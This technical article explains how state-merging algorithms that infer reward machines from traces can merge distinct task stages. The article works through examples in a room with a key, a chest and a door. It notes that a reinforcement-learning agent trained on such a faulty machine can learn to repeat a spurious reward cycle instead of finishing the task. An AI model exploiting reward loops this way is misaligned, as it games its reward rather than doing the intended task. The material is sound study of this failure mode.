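# Reward cycles created when state-merging inference collapses distinct task stages

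## Tasks with stages and the machines that represent them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Many tasks have stages, and the reward for an action depends on the stage the agent has reached. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks the stage and sets the reward to match. People can write one by hand, or an algorithm can infer one from records of past runs. Inference sometimes merges two distinct stages, and the resulting machine may then repeatedly reward a step that the real task rewards only once. Such a loop is a spurious reward cycle, and an agent trained on the faulty machine can learn to repeat it instead of finishing the task.

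### Rewards that depend on history

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The reward depends only on the current step, not on how the agent got there.

Many ordinary rewards break that rule. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the robot's state lists only current requests and deliveries, two deliveries that look identical can earn different rewards, and nothing in the state accounts for the difference. Rewards of this kind are called non-Markovian. A robot that treats them as Markovian may learn never to make coffee, or to make it all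 the time, whatever the user wants, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty for making coffee is.

The solution is to add the missing history to the state. In the coffee example, one yes-or-no variable is enough to record whether an order is outstanding. Gaon and Brafman's other example gives a reward for food only if the diner has washed their hands and not dirtied them since. The extra variable must switch back if the hands get dirty again, so progress can be lost. Planning researchers used this method before learning researchers did. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) present planning software that takes a description of the reward in temporal logic and translates the whole problem into an equivalent MDP. This requires someone to supply the description, which a learning agent usually doesn't have at the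 start.

The importance of history is easiest to see in an environment with no other structure. Gaon and Brafman set up a row of slot-machine arms whose state never changed and rewarded sequences of pulls, such as arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. Once it stops exploring, an agent without memory pulls the same arm forever and earns nothing. When the experimenters supplied the right memory in advance, two standard learning algorithms found the best policy within the first 100,000 steps, before the first scheduled test.

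In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) asked a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) to judge progress on the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from shuffled frames. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of events. When the researchers painted visited objects yellow, so that each frame showed what had already been reached, the correlation rose to 0.88.

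### Labels, traces and machines

An environment may have a vast number of states, most of them irrelevant to the task. A label is the task event that occurs at a step, such as "chest opened". A labelling function extracts it from the raw transition, which consists of the state before, the action, and the state after. In the general definition a label is a set of events, since several can happen at once, but one event per step is enough here. A trace is a recorded sequence of labels with the reward received at each step.

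For the machine itself, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use a Mealy machine, the textbook kind of finite-state machine that produces an output on every transition. It has four working parts:

- a finite set of states, U
- a start state, u0
- a transition function δ, where δ(u, ℓ) is the state that follows when label ℓ occurs in state u
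- an output function σ, where σ(u, ℓ) is the reward for that transition

The machine starts in state u0 and processes the trace's labels in order. For each label ℓ, it outputs the reward σ(u, ℓ), where u is its current state, and moves to state δ(u, ℓ). The machine fits the trace if its outputs equal the recorded rewards.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed such machines in 2018. Their 2020 paper, *Reward Machines*, also allows terminal states, which end the episode. It describes a machine for delivering coffee to an office, with two working states. The agent earns nothing in the first state and moves to the second by getting the coffee, where it earns the reward by reaching the office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, say that each state encodes how far the agent has advanced toward the goal.

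A stage is a point of progress in the true task, after which the same events may bring different rewards. Xu and colleagues call two machine states equivalent if every possible sequence of labels produces the same rewards from both. This definition makes the idea of a stage exact. Two histories have reached different stages if at least one continuation produces different rewards after one than after the other, and in a machine with no redundant states, each state is one stage.

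Stages in this sense are distinguished only by reward. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a small house in which the agent must fetch a key, enter a locked room, reach the toilet there, and then sit on a sofa in another room. Sitting on the sofa gives a reward of 1 after the agent has reached the toilet and 0 before. The smallest correct reward machine has only two states, "toilet not reached" and "toilet reached". It doesn't include the key, which affects where the agent can go but has no separate effect on the reward for sitting down. Wu and colleagues use a second machine to track the doors.

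Reward machines cannot keep an open-ended count, such as how often the agent has visited a place, because they have finitely many states. They can contain loops, though, and some loops should give reward. In the coffee-on-request task, a delivery returns the robot to "no order outstanding", and the next request starts a new round that correctly gives reward again. One of Parac and Ardon's test tasks requires the agent to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle repeatedly. Whether a loop that gives reward is a fault therefore depends on the task.

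### The key, the chest and the door

A toy task is enough to show how the fault arises. An agent is in a room with a key, a locked chest and a door, and the task has three labels:

- k: take the key
- c: open the chest
- d: leave by the door, which ends the episode

Taking the key gives a reward of 0. Opening the chest with the key (c) gives 1 the first time and 0 after that. Leaving (d) gives 5 if the chest is open and 0 if it is shut. The label c records the attempt to open the chest, so it can also occur without the key, in which case the chest stays locked and the agent earns 0. Each event takes one step, and all three are available until the agent leaves.

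Each cell of the table gives the reward and then the next state.

| State | k | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0: no key (start) | 0, to u1 | 0, stay in u0 | 0, end |
| u1: key in hand, chest shut | 0, stay in u1 | 1, to u2 | 0, end |
| u2: chest open | 0, stay in u2 | 0, stay in u2 | 5, end |

Each of the three rows is a stage. Rows u0 and u1 differ only in the reward for c, and rows u0 and u2 differ only in the reward for d.

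Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward function if they disagree only on label sequences that the environment never permits. In this room every event is always available, so the agent can produce any sequence that stops at the first d. A machine that assigns the wrong reward to one of these sequences therefore does not encode the task's reward function.

To compare traces, an agent needs a single number for each. The standard choice is the discounted return, the sum of the rewards with each later one shrunk by a further factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

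G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps away for 81%. The agent maximises the expected value of G because actions may have uncertain results, although in the room they do not.

On the trace k, c, d, the machine starts in u0, gives a reward of 0 for the key and moves to u1, gives 1 for the chest and moves to u2, then gives 5 for the door. The rewards add up to 6, and the discounted return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95.

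The trace k, c, c, d contains a wasted step. The machine is already in u2 when the second c occurs, so the reward for that step is 0 and the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 5. The undiscounted sum is still 6, but the door comes one step later, so the discounted return falls to 0.9 + 0.729 × 5 = 4.545.

In the trace c, k, d, the agent does the same three things as in the first trace, but in a different order. The c leaves the machine in u0, k moves it to u1, and d ends the episode with the chest shut. All three rewards are 0.

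The room is artificial, but tasks with this pattern are common. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) train agents in grid worlds with keys and locked doors, using machines that give incremental rewards for collecting a key or opening a door on the way to the final goal.

### Planning over pairs of states

An agent with a reward machine chooses its actions based on a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) aptly describes the machine's state as an external memory. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves from s to s′ and the labelling function produces a label ℓ. The machine then gives the reward σ(u, ℓ) and moves to u′ = δ(u, ℓ), so the new pair is (s′, u′). Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that these pairs form an ordinary MDP, in which every policy has the same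 expected discounted return as in the original task. Standard algorithms apply again because u records the history that the reward depends on.

One of those is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a at the pair (s, u) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it shifts the estimate some way toward

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. The machine also allows a shortcut, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experience. One real step can update the estimates for every machine state at once, because δ and σ give the reward and the next machine state that would have followed from each. An agent that tries the chest without the key thereby also learns what c is worth with the key in hand.

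In the room the environment's own state adds nothing, since every event is always possible, and the pair shrinks to u. The best plan then takes three lines of arithmetic, worked backwards:

- In u2 the agent should leave at once, for 5. Any other event costs a step and brings the value down to 4.5.
- In u1 opening the chest is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and leaving is worth 0.
- In u0 taking the key is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95.

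So the best policy is k, c, d, which earns 4.95. An agent that ignores u and always takes the same action earns 0. Choosing uniformly at random among the three events gives an expected return of about 0.97.

The calculation uses the table as given, so if an entry were wrong, it would find the best policy for the incorrect table just as reliably as for a correct one.

The table can come from a person, a language model or data. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes writing machines by hand as labour-intensive and prone to errors that can cause unintended robot behaviour. Parac and Ardon had a language model produce machines for twelve tasks, ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 agreed with an expert's version on every trace, and the other six were malformed. Inference from traces is for cases where nobody can state the reward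 structure beforehand, which Xu and colleagues regard as the realistic assumption in many situations. Some inference errors start with bad labels, and Parac and colleagues built their method for sensors that misreport events. A spurious reward cycle, however, can arise without bad data. State merging, a fast and widely used inference method, may join two stages that the recorded traces do not distinguish, even if every recorded label and reward is correct and the inferred machine reproduces them all.

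## How state merging turns traces into a machine

State merging starts from a machine that reproduces only the recorded traces, then shrinks it by joining states. Each join also makes the machine assign rewards to unrecorded label sequences. Merging is necessary because traces never cover everything an agent might do, but it can also combine two distinct task stages into one state.

### The prefix tree

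The starting machine is a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. The root stands for the empty beginning, before any event. Two traces share nodes until they differ, then split into separate branches. Each edge carries a label and the reward the agent received for it.

In the room with the key, the chest and the door, the traces k, c, d and c, k, d differ from the first event, so they share only the root of their tree. The tree has seven nodes. Two of these are leaves, meaning nothing was recorded after them. A leaf looks the same whether the task ended there or the recording stopped.

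The tree fits every trace by construction. Xu and colleagues note that its output is undefined for any other sequence. For example, the small tree above has no reward for k, c, c because neither trace begins that way. The tree can also have up to one node per recorded event, so a task with three stages may produce thousands of nodes. Merging is an attempt to sort them back into three groups.

### Folding

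Joining two nodes can leave the new node with two transitions on the same label. A reward machine allows only one next state per label, so the algorithm must also join the two nodes those transitions lead to. That can cause the same conflict further down, so the algorithm keeps joining nodes until every state has at most one transition per label. These forced merges are called folding.

Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, which describes an open-source library for learning automata, work through a small example. With rewards in place of their output letters, it has three traces over the labels x and y:

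- x, x, x with rewards 0, 0, 0
- x, x, y with rewards 0, 0, 1
- y with reward 1

The prefix tree has six nodes.

| Node | Beginning | Recorded next steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | x: 0, to 2; y: 1, to 3 |
| 2 | x | x: 0, to 4 |
| 3 | y | none |
| 4 | x, x | x: 0, to 5; y: 1, to 6 |
| 5 | x, x, x | none |
| 6 | x, x, y | none |

Suppose the algorithm merges nodes 1 and 2. The x transition from node 1 to node 2 now loops back to the merged node, which also has an x transition to node 4, so node 4 must join it. Node 4 has an x transition to node 5, so node 5 joins too. Nodes 3 and 6 merge with each other because y leads from node 1 to node 3 and from node 4 to node 6.

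A single merge decision has reduced six nodes to two states. In the first state, x loops back with reward 0, and y gives reward 1 and leads to the second state, where the traces record nothing further. The merge is accepted because all the rewards that folding combined agree: x gives 0 at nodes 1, 2 and 4, and y gives 1 at nodes 1 and 4.

The new machine gives a reward of 1 for y after any number of x's, but the traces contain y only after zero or two x's. Gaon and Brafman describe the simplest case, in which merging the start node with the node after an event a creates a loop on a. Whatever holds for the empty history then holds after any number of a's.

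### The red and blue procedure

Trying every pair of nodes would be slow, so most implementations restrict the candidates by colouring the nodes. Red nodes are states the algorithm has accepted as distinct. Blue nodes are the non-red direct successors of red nodes. The algorithm ignores all other nodes until they become blue. Only the root is red at the start. The algorithm then tries to merge each blue node with a red one.

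```
build the prefix tree from the traces
red  = {root}
blue = successors of the root

while blue is not empty:
    b = first blue node in a fixed order
    for each red node r, in order:
        merge b into r, then fold
        if every trace still gets its recorded rewards:
            keep the merge and stop trying
        otherwise:
            undo the merge
    if b fitted no red node:
        make b red
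    blue = successors of red nodes that are not red

return the red nodes and their transitions
```

Von Berg and Aichernig's second example changes one reward in the tree, so that y gives 0 after x, x but still gives 1 at the start.

1. The algorithm tries node 2 against node 1. Folding pulls in node 4, and y now has reward 1 at node 1 and reward 0 at node 4. The merge fails, and node 2 becomes red.
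2. It tries node 3 against node 1. Node 3 is a leaf, so there is nothing to compare and the merge stands. The label y becomes a loop at node 1 with reward 1.
3. Node 4 fails against node 1, again because of y, but fits node 2. Folding pulls in node 5, and node 6 becomes a successor of node 2.
4. Node 6 is also a leaf, and it goes into node 1.

The finished machine has two states and reproduces all three traces.

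| State | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, to 2 | 1, stay in 1 |
| 2 | 0, stay in 2 | 0, to 1 |

The failed merge in step 1 shows why the reward check has to include folding. Nodes 1 and 2 agree on every continuation recorded for both (x and x, x). The conflict appears only when folding puts node 4 into the same state as node 1. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, warn against shortcuts that compare two nodes without accounting for loops in the red part of the machine.

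They also prove that inferring a machine with *n* states and *a* labels takes at most *n*(*a* − 1) + 1 merges, not counting those forced by folding. The example has two states and two labels, and it reaches the limit of three. The algorithm never revisits a merge it has kept, so all three have to be right.

### What blocks a merge

Only an observed disagreement blocks a merge. Wu and colleagues define the test for a single pair of nodes, u and v, roughly like this:

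u and v are compatible if, for every input i recorded at both, reward(u, i) = reward(v, i).

The condition applies only to inputs recorded at both nodes, so it holds automatically when the nodes have no recorded input in common. Folding adds no checks in that case, since it starts only when both nodes have a transition on the same label. Two nodes with no continuation in common are therefore always compatible.

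The single trace k, c, d from the room already contains such a pair. The only event recorded after the node reached by k is c, and the only event recorded after the node reached by k, c is d. The two nodes pass the test, although the first belongs to stage u1 (key in hand, chest shut) and the second to stage u2 (chest open).

A leaf is compatible with every node because it has no recorded next step. This is a particular weakness of machines that put their rewards on transitions. Much of the literature concerns deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which only accept or reject a sequence. Each leaf in a DFA has its own "accept" or "reject" mark, which can conflict with another node's mark, but a leaf in a reward machine has no reward of its own. Since the procedure tries the root first, it merges any node that is still a leaf when the procedure reaches it into the start state.

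Both leaf merges in the example happened that way, and the data supported neither. After step 2, the machine gives a reward of 1 for every y in y, y, y, although the only trace that begins with y stops after one. In step 4, the algorithm could equally have merged node 6 into node 2. The resulting machine would also have two states and fit all three traces. The two machines differ on a further y after x, x, y, which earns 1 in the original machine and 0 in the alternative. The order in which the algorithm tried the red nodes determined which machine it produced.

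Lang and colleagues call most merges on sparse data "hopeful guesses". Each merge constrains later ones, so a wrong guess can force more wrong merges or block correct ones. Gaon and Brafman observe that a wrong merge does more damage the earlier it happens.

### RPNI and RPNI-RM

State-merging algorithms differ mainly in what evidence they require before merging two states. RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, is the least demanding of the standard algorithms. It accepts the first merge that doesn't contradict the data. The original version learned DFAs from accepted and rejected sequences, and later researchers extended it to machines with outputs.

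Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, demonstrates state merging for Mealy machines on a coffee machine. Pressing the button without paying returns the machine to its initial display. The node after that press agrees with the root on everything they share, so the two merge. The node after inserting a coin stays separate because pressing the button there produces coffee. In the finished model, one state has no transition for inserting a coin because no trace contains that event at that point.

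RPNI-RM is Xu and colleagues' adaptation of RPNI for reward machines. It keeps a merge if the machine still gives the recorded reward at every step of every trace, and its running time is polynomial in the number of recorded symbols. When no merges remain, it sends every missing transition to an extra state with a fixed but arbitrary output. The finished table therefore contains entries from the traces, entries from merges, and filler, but does not mark which are which.

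Xu and colleagues offer RPNI-RM as a faster inference step for an algorithm that alternates between inferring a machine and training an agent on it. The original version infers a machine with the fewest states that fit the stored traces, and they prove that it converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough. The proof does not apply to RPNI-RM, but they report that policies usually converge in practice.

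### Merging by evidence

Evidence-driven state merging, or EDSM, came from the Abbadingo One competition, whose entrants had to reconstruct hidden automata of 64 to 512 states from sparse examples. Rodney Price's winning idea was to score the possible merges and perform the highest-scoring one first. A merge earns one point each time the algorithm compares two marks and finds them equal, and a single mismatch rules it out. On 1,000 random problems near the limit of the method, the reference version solved 379, while an older merging algorithm without scores solved 26.

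The same count works for rewards. In the first version of the x and y tree, merging nodes 1 and 2 scores three points, because folding makes two comparisons for x and one for y. Merging a leaf scores none. Lang and colleagues stress that pairing a marked node with an unmarked one provides no evidence, and they blame an earlier algorithm's poor results partly on a score that counted such pairs.

Implementations do not always follow this. Von Berg and Aichernig compute the score as the number of nodes that enter a merge minus the number of groups that come out, which gives 6 − 2 = 4 for the same merge. This formula also gives a leaf merge a point, even though the algorithm has compared no rewards.

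EDSM's accuracy also depends on when nodes turn red. It works better when it first promotes to red any blue node that can't be merged with a red node, and merges only when no such nodes are left. By then it has more possible merges to choose from. Reversing the two steps raised the median error rate from 0.4% to 39% in one set of tests.

None of this changes which merges are allowed. The reference algorithm sets no minimum score, so a merge that scores zero is still valid, although a minimum is an obvious safeguard. Merges without evidence come last and so do less damage to other decisions, but they still happen. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) describes a related rule in the software that Gaon and Brafman used for their experiments. The software usually handles the most frequently visited nodes first, because those have the most data.

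### Merging by similarity

The k-tails method, which Biermann and Feldman introduced in 1972, merges two nodes if they have the same set of recorded continuations up to a fixed length (the k in the name, unrelated to the key). A continuation recorded at only one node counts as a difference, so a leaf matches only other leaves. With a length limit of 1, the node after k and the node after k, c in the room's trace stay separate, because the first continues with c and the second with d.

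K-tails can leave many copies of one stage, because two visits to the same stage rarely have identical continuations in a small set of traces. A shorter limit on continuation length makes matches more likely, but the method then cannot distinguish stages whose continuations differ only beyond that limit. The original method also does no folding, so its result may be nondeterministic and need further merges before it can serve as a reward machine.

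ALERGIA, a method for systems that behave randomly, replaces the yes-or-no check with a statistical test. Its tree stores how often each transition occurred. Suppose an event followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of n₂ visits to the other. The two frequencies count as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where α sets how strict the test is, and a smaller α permits more merges. The algorithm repeats the test for all the nodes that follow. Muškardin describes IOALERGIA, an existing adaptation for systems with inputs and outputs, which compares how often each input led to each output. A faulty coffee machine that delivers 90% of the time can then come out as one that delivers in six cases out of seven, simply because the data contain seven cases.

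The test is very lenient when events are rare. With α = 0.05 and at most seven visits to each node, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so even frequencies of 0% and 100% pass. If opening the chest gave 0 on all three visits to one node and 1 on all three visits to another, RPNI would keep the nodes apart, but ALERGIA could merge them and treat the reward as random. That is reasonable if rewards are random, but in the room it would discard correct evidence.

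### DB-RPNI

Wu and colleagues' DB-RPNI, from August 2025, goes back to the strict test but arranges the data differently. "DB" stands for dual behaviour, because the machine has two kinds of input: labels, which move it to a new state without producing a reward, and observation-action pairs, which produce a reward without changing the state. A node can therefore hold many recorded rewards, one for each pair tried there, so there are more chances for two nodes' rewards to conflict. Before merging, the algorithm removes any pair that always gave the same reward, since it cannot distinguish states.

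The method comes with a guarantee. It returns the smallest correct machine if the traces are "structure complete", which requires that:

- the traces visit every state of the true machine
- they use every transition
- for any two recorded beginnings that lead to different states, some input gave different rewards after each

RPNI has a similar guarantee for a "characteristic sample". The third requirement is hard to meet because it applies to every recorded beginning, including those that stop near the end of a trace, where little follows. Wu and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that in practice the traces only need enough evidence to prevent wrong merges. But an agent that does not know the real machine cannot directly check whether its traces meet even this weaker condition.

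On structure-complete data, the running time is O(|U|·|L|·T·F), where |U| is the number of states in the true machine, |L| the number of labels, T the number of tree nodes and F the largest number of rewards recorded at one node. This is linear in T when the other values are fixed. If the data are not structure-complete, the bound is O(T³·F).

### Choosing all the merges at once

All the procedures so far are greedy in their basic form, committing to one merge at a time. The alternative is to search for a complete set of merges that fits together. *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers* (Heule and Verwer, 2010) translates the problem into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values of the formula's variables that make it true.

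The translation treats merging as colouring. Every node of the prefix tree gets one of C colours, and all nodes of one colour become one state. For a reward machine, the formula has to enforce two rules:

- Nodes of the same colour may not have different recorded rewards for the same label.
- If two nodes have the same colour, their successors on the same label must have the same colour too.

The second rule expresses folding as a constraint. The search starts with a small C and raises it by one until the solver finds a solution. This solution is a minimal consistent machine, which fits the traces with the fewest possible states. According to *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016), the number of clauses in the formula grows as C² times the number of tree nodes. Heule and Verwer shorten the search by first finding a group of nodes that all conflict with one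 another, since each of them needs its own colour.

Xu and colleagues use this kind of search in the version of their algorithm that has the convergence proof. But "exact" refers only to the number of states. In the second x and y example, one state is not enough, because y has earned both 0 and 1. Two states are enough, and the solver may return either of the two-state machines that differ on a further y. As in RPNI, only an observed disagreement forces two nodes to stay separate, and minimising the number of states favours merging stages that the traces do not distinguish.

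Finding the smallest machine is also hard. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether a consistent machine exists with at most a given number of states is NP-complete. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold's proof was about Mealy machines, so it applies directly to reward machines. They also corrected errors in the later versions of the proof for DFAs with two input symbols.

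The difficulty comes from a link with graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) retell a short version of Zhang's argument in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*. In terms of rewards, each point becomes a tree node one step from the root, and each connection becomes a label that gives 1 after one of its two points and 0 after the other. Two nodes can then merge if and only if their points are unconnected. The nodes fit into K states exactly when K colours are enough, so a fast method for finding the smallest machine would also be a fast method for colouring.

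Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-complete even if the data consist of one trace with two labels and two outputs. For several traces, they show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine whose size is within a fixed power of the smallest machine's size. Whether a good approximation exists for a single trace remains open.

These are worst cases, but exact methods also slow down quickly on ordinary tasks. On a 4×4 grid with four task phases, another exact method, based on integer programming, took about 5,500 seconds, while DB-RPNI took 3.9 seconds.

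## How a merge creates a reward cycle or skips a prerequisite

A prefix tree has no loops, because every event leads to a new node further from the root. Some implementations add loops to fill in missing transitions, but every other loop in the finished machine comes from merging. *Human in the Loop* (2017), a paper about letting a person guide the merging, presents these loops as the way the method generalises, with the algorithm looking for repeated patterns in the traces and building matching cycles. Merging works the same way whether the task really repeats or rewards a step only once.

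### What a merge adds

In what follows, a node's name is the sequence of labels that leads to it, so node kc is the node after k and then c. Write [x] for the machine state that contains tree node x. Every merge the algorithm keeps, with its folding, preserves two facts about the tree:

- If label ℓ leads from node x to node y in the tree, it leads from [x] to [y] in the machine.
- That transition gives the reward recorded in the tree.

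Suppose node w is below node v, and the path from v to w has the rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₘ. If a merge joins v and w, then [v] and [w] are the same state, so the path becomes a loop. Each lap gives r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, and if this sum is positive, the merge has created a reward cycle. No later merge can remove the cycle, because merging never separates nodes that are already in the same state.

The smallest case is a node merged with its successor, which turns the transition between them into a loop, like the loop on a in Gaon and Brafman's example. They add that if the tree already contains a node for the sequence a, a, that node must be merged too. A second a in the recorded data can therefore reveal the mistake, but only if it differs from the first in some way.

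Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, show the same effect in automata that accept or reject strings. Their tree accepts two strings, aa and b, and rejects ba. Merging the node after a with the node after aa creates a loop, so the resulting automaton accepts b and any positive number of a's. Unwanted loops like this are a long-standing problem. *Software Agents*, which describes a program that learns to complete a user's notes, gives fewer "extraneous loops" as one reason to consider a tree-based representation.

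The merge can also let an agent skip a prerequisite. State [v] now includes every event recorded at w, with its reward, so an agent that has only reached v can collect a reward that the traces earned only at w, without the steps in between. A single merge of a node with its descendant can therefore produce both a loop and a prerequisite skip. If w is a leaf, it has no recorded events to add to [v], so the merge can produce only the loop.

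Two merges can also close a loop when neither of them joins a node to its own descendant. The seven-node tree for the traces k, c, d and c, k, d contains an example:

1. Nodes kc and c lie on different branches. The only event recorded after the first is d, and the only event recorded after the second is k, so nothing blocks a merge.
2. Nodes k and ck also lie on different branches. The recorded events are c and d, so nothing blocks this merge either.

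With only one of these merges, the machine has no loops. With both, c leads from the state containing node k to the state containing node c and gives 1, and k leads back and gives 0, so alternating c and k gives a reward of 1 every two steps. The second merge is correct, since the agent has the key and the chest is shut after k and after c, k, but it completes a loop that the first merge made possible. RPNI takes another route through this tree, but the compatibility test permits both merges. So checking whether each merge joins an ancestor and its descendant in the original tree would miss some loops.

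Merging states of a finite automaton produces a quotient automaton, which accepts everything the original accepted and usually more. If the merged states were equivalent, it accepts nothing new. A merged reward machine therefore keeps the rewards of every recorded sequence and usually assigns rewards to many others. According to *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), how the merged automaton generalises depends on the rule for choosing merges.

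Each tree node belongs to one stage of the true task. If every state of the merged machine contains nodes from only one stage, then each of its transitions copies a transition of the true machine, and every reward it gives is correct, even over repeated laps or on new sequences. So any false reward that doesn't come from filler results from at least one state that mixes stages.

Mixing stages does not always cause harm. The algorithm merges the leaf node after d with the start state, which is harmless because the episode has already ended. The runs below omit that merge.

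### Four samples from the room

The room with the key, the chest and the door is small enough that we can follow every merge. RPNI takes the blue nodes in order of length, breaking ties in the order k, c, d, and compares each with the red nodes in the order they became red. The correct answer has three states: no key (u0), key in hand with the chest shut (u1), and chest open (u2).

**One trace: k, c, d with rewards 0, 1, 5.** This is the best possible run, and the tree is a single chain.

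1. Node k against the root: the only event recorded at the root is k, and the only one at node k is c. They merge, and k becomes a loop with reward 0.
2. Node kc against the root: the only event recorded at node kc is d, which the root does not have yet. They merge, and c becomes a loop with reward 1.

The finished machine has one state, in which k gives 0, c gives 1 and d gives 5. It reproduces the trace, but it also gives a total reward of 3 for c, c, c, although the agent has no key, and 5 for walking straight out of the door. Merging removed all the task's structure because no event occurs twice in the trace, so the algorithm never had two rewards for the same event to compare.

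**Adding the trace c with reward 0.** The agent tries the chest without the key and the recording stops there.

1. Node k against the root: c gives 1 at node k and 0 at the root. The merge fails, and node k becomes red.
2. Node c against the root: node c is a leaf, so it merges. This is correct, because a failed attempt on the chest leaves the agent at the starting stage.
3. Node kc against the root: the only event recorded at node kc is d, which is still unrecorded at the root. They merge.

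In this and the following tables, a dash marks a transition that no trace defines.

| State | Tree nodes | k | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root, c, kc | 0, to 2 | 0, stay in 1 | 5, end |
| 2 | k | – | 1, to 1 | – |

With the new trace included, the machine requires a key to open the chest. But opening the chest now leads back to the start, where the agent can apparently take the key and open the chest again. Each pass through the loop k, c gives a reward of 1. The same merge also gives the start state the reward for leaving, so d gives 5 immediately.

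Node kc would have fitted state 2 just as well, since nothing recorded at node k conflicts with it. Node kc belongs in a third state, but no conflict forces RPNI to create one.

**Adding the trace d with reward 0.** The agent leaves at once and gets nothing, which corrects the most glaring error so far.

1. Node k fails against the root, as before, and becomes red. Node c merges with the root.
2. Node kc against the root: d gives 5 at node kc and 0 at the root. The merge fails.
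3. Node kc against node k: the recorded events are d and c, with none in common. They merge.

| State | Tree nodes | k | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root, c | 0, to 2 | 0, stay in 1 | 0, end |
| 2 | k, kc | – | 1, stay in 2 | 5, end |

Two comparisons have produced two states, which roughly mean "no key" and "key". The stage with the chest open has no state of its own. Node kc directly follows node k, so merging them has turned the event between them into a loop, and once the agent has the key, every further c gives a reward of 1. d also works from that state now, so the sequence k, d gives a reward of 5 with the chest still shut.

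This machine fits more data than the previous one but is arguably worse, because its loop takes one step instead of two.

We can add the trace k, c, c with rewards 0, 1, 0, in which the agent tries the open chest again and gets nothing. This trace directly contradicts the loop on c.

1. Node k fails against the root and becomes red. Node c merges with the root.
2. Node kc against the root: the merge fails on d, with rewards of 5 and 0.
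3. Node kc against node k: the merge fails on c, with rewards of 0 and 1. Node kc becomes red, and for the first time each stage has its own state.
4. Node kcc against the root: node kcc is a leaf, so it merges.

| State | Tree nodes | k | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root, c, kcc | 0, to 2 | 0, stay in 1 | 0, end |
| 2 | k | – | 1, to 3 | – |
| 3 | kc | – | 0, to 1 | 5, end |

The trace that removed one loop also added a new leaf, which created another loop. An unnecessary second attempt to open the chest now takes the machine from state 3 back to the start, so repeating k, c, c gives a reward of 1 each time. The error can also reduce the agent's reward. The sequence k, c, c, d earns a total of 1 from the machine but 6 in the actual room, because the machine's state no longer records that the chest is open.

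The leaf could have merged with any of the three states without contradicting a trace. Merging it with state 1 creates the loop just described. Joining state 2 would create a shorter loop, in which c, c leads from state 2 to state 3 and back, giving a reward of 1 every two steps. Only the merge with state 3 is correct. RPNI chooses state 1 because it compares that state first. The same rule correctly put node c in state 1, so the order of comparison doesn't indicate whether a merge is correct.

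The fourth machine has the right number of states but is still wrong. Soubki and Heinz found the same problem in tests on 1,140 formal languages with three training sets each. When the learned automaton had exactly as many states as the target, average accuracy was 94% for RPNI and 89% for EDSM, the variant that ranks merges by evidence. About a quarter of all the experiments produced automata smaller than the target, which necessarily overgeneralise because they make too few distinctions. Most of the rest produced automata larger than the target, so undermerging is also common.

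### How the errors move

The next table shows the total reward for six sequences in the real room and in each of the four machines. A dash means that the sequence reaches an undefined transition, which an implementation needs some convention to handle.

| Sequence | Room | 1 trace | 2 traces | 3 traces | 4 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| k, d | 0 | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| k, c, c, c | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
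| k, c, k, c | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| k, c, c, k, c, c | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 2 |
| k, c, c, d | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Adding traces does not steadily improve the learned machine. The second machine handles k, c, c, c and k, c, c, d correctly, but the third gets both wrong. This happened because a new trace can block a bad merge without identifying the right one. In the third sample, the reward of 0 for d stopped node kc from joining the root, so the node joined the next state on the list instead.

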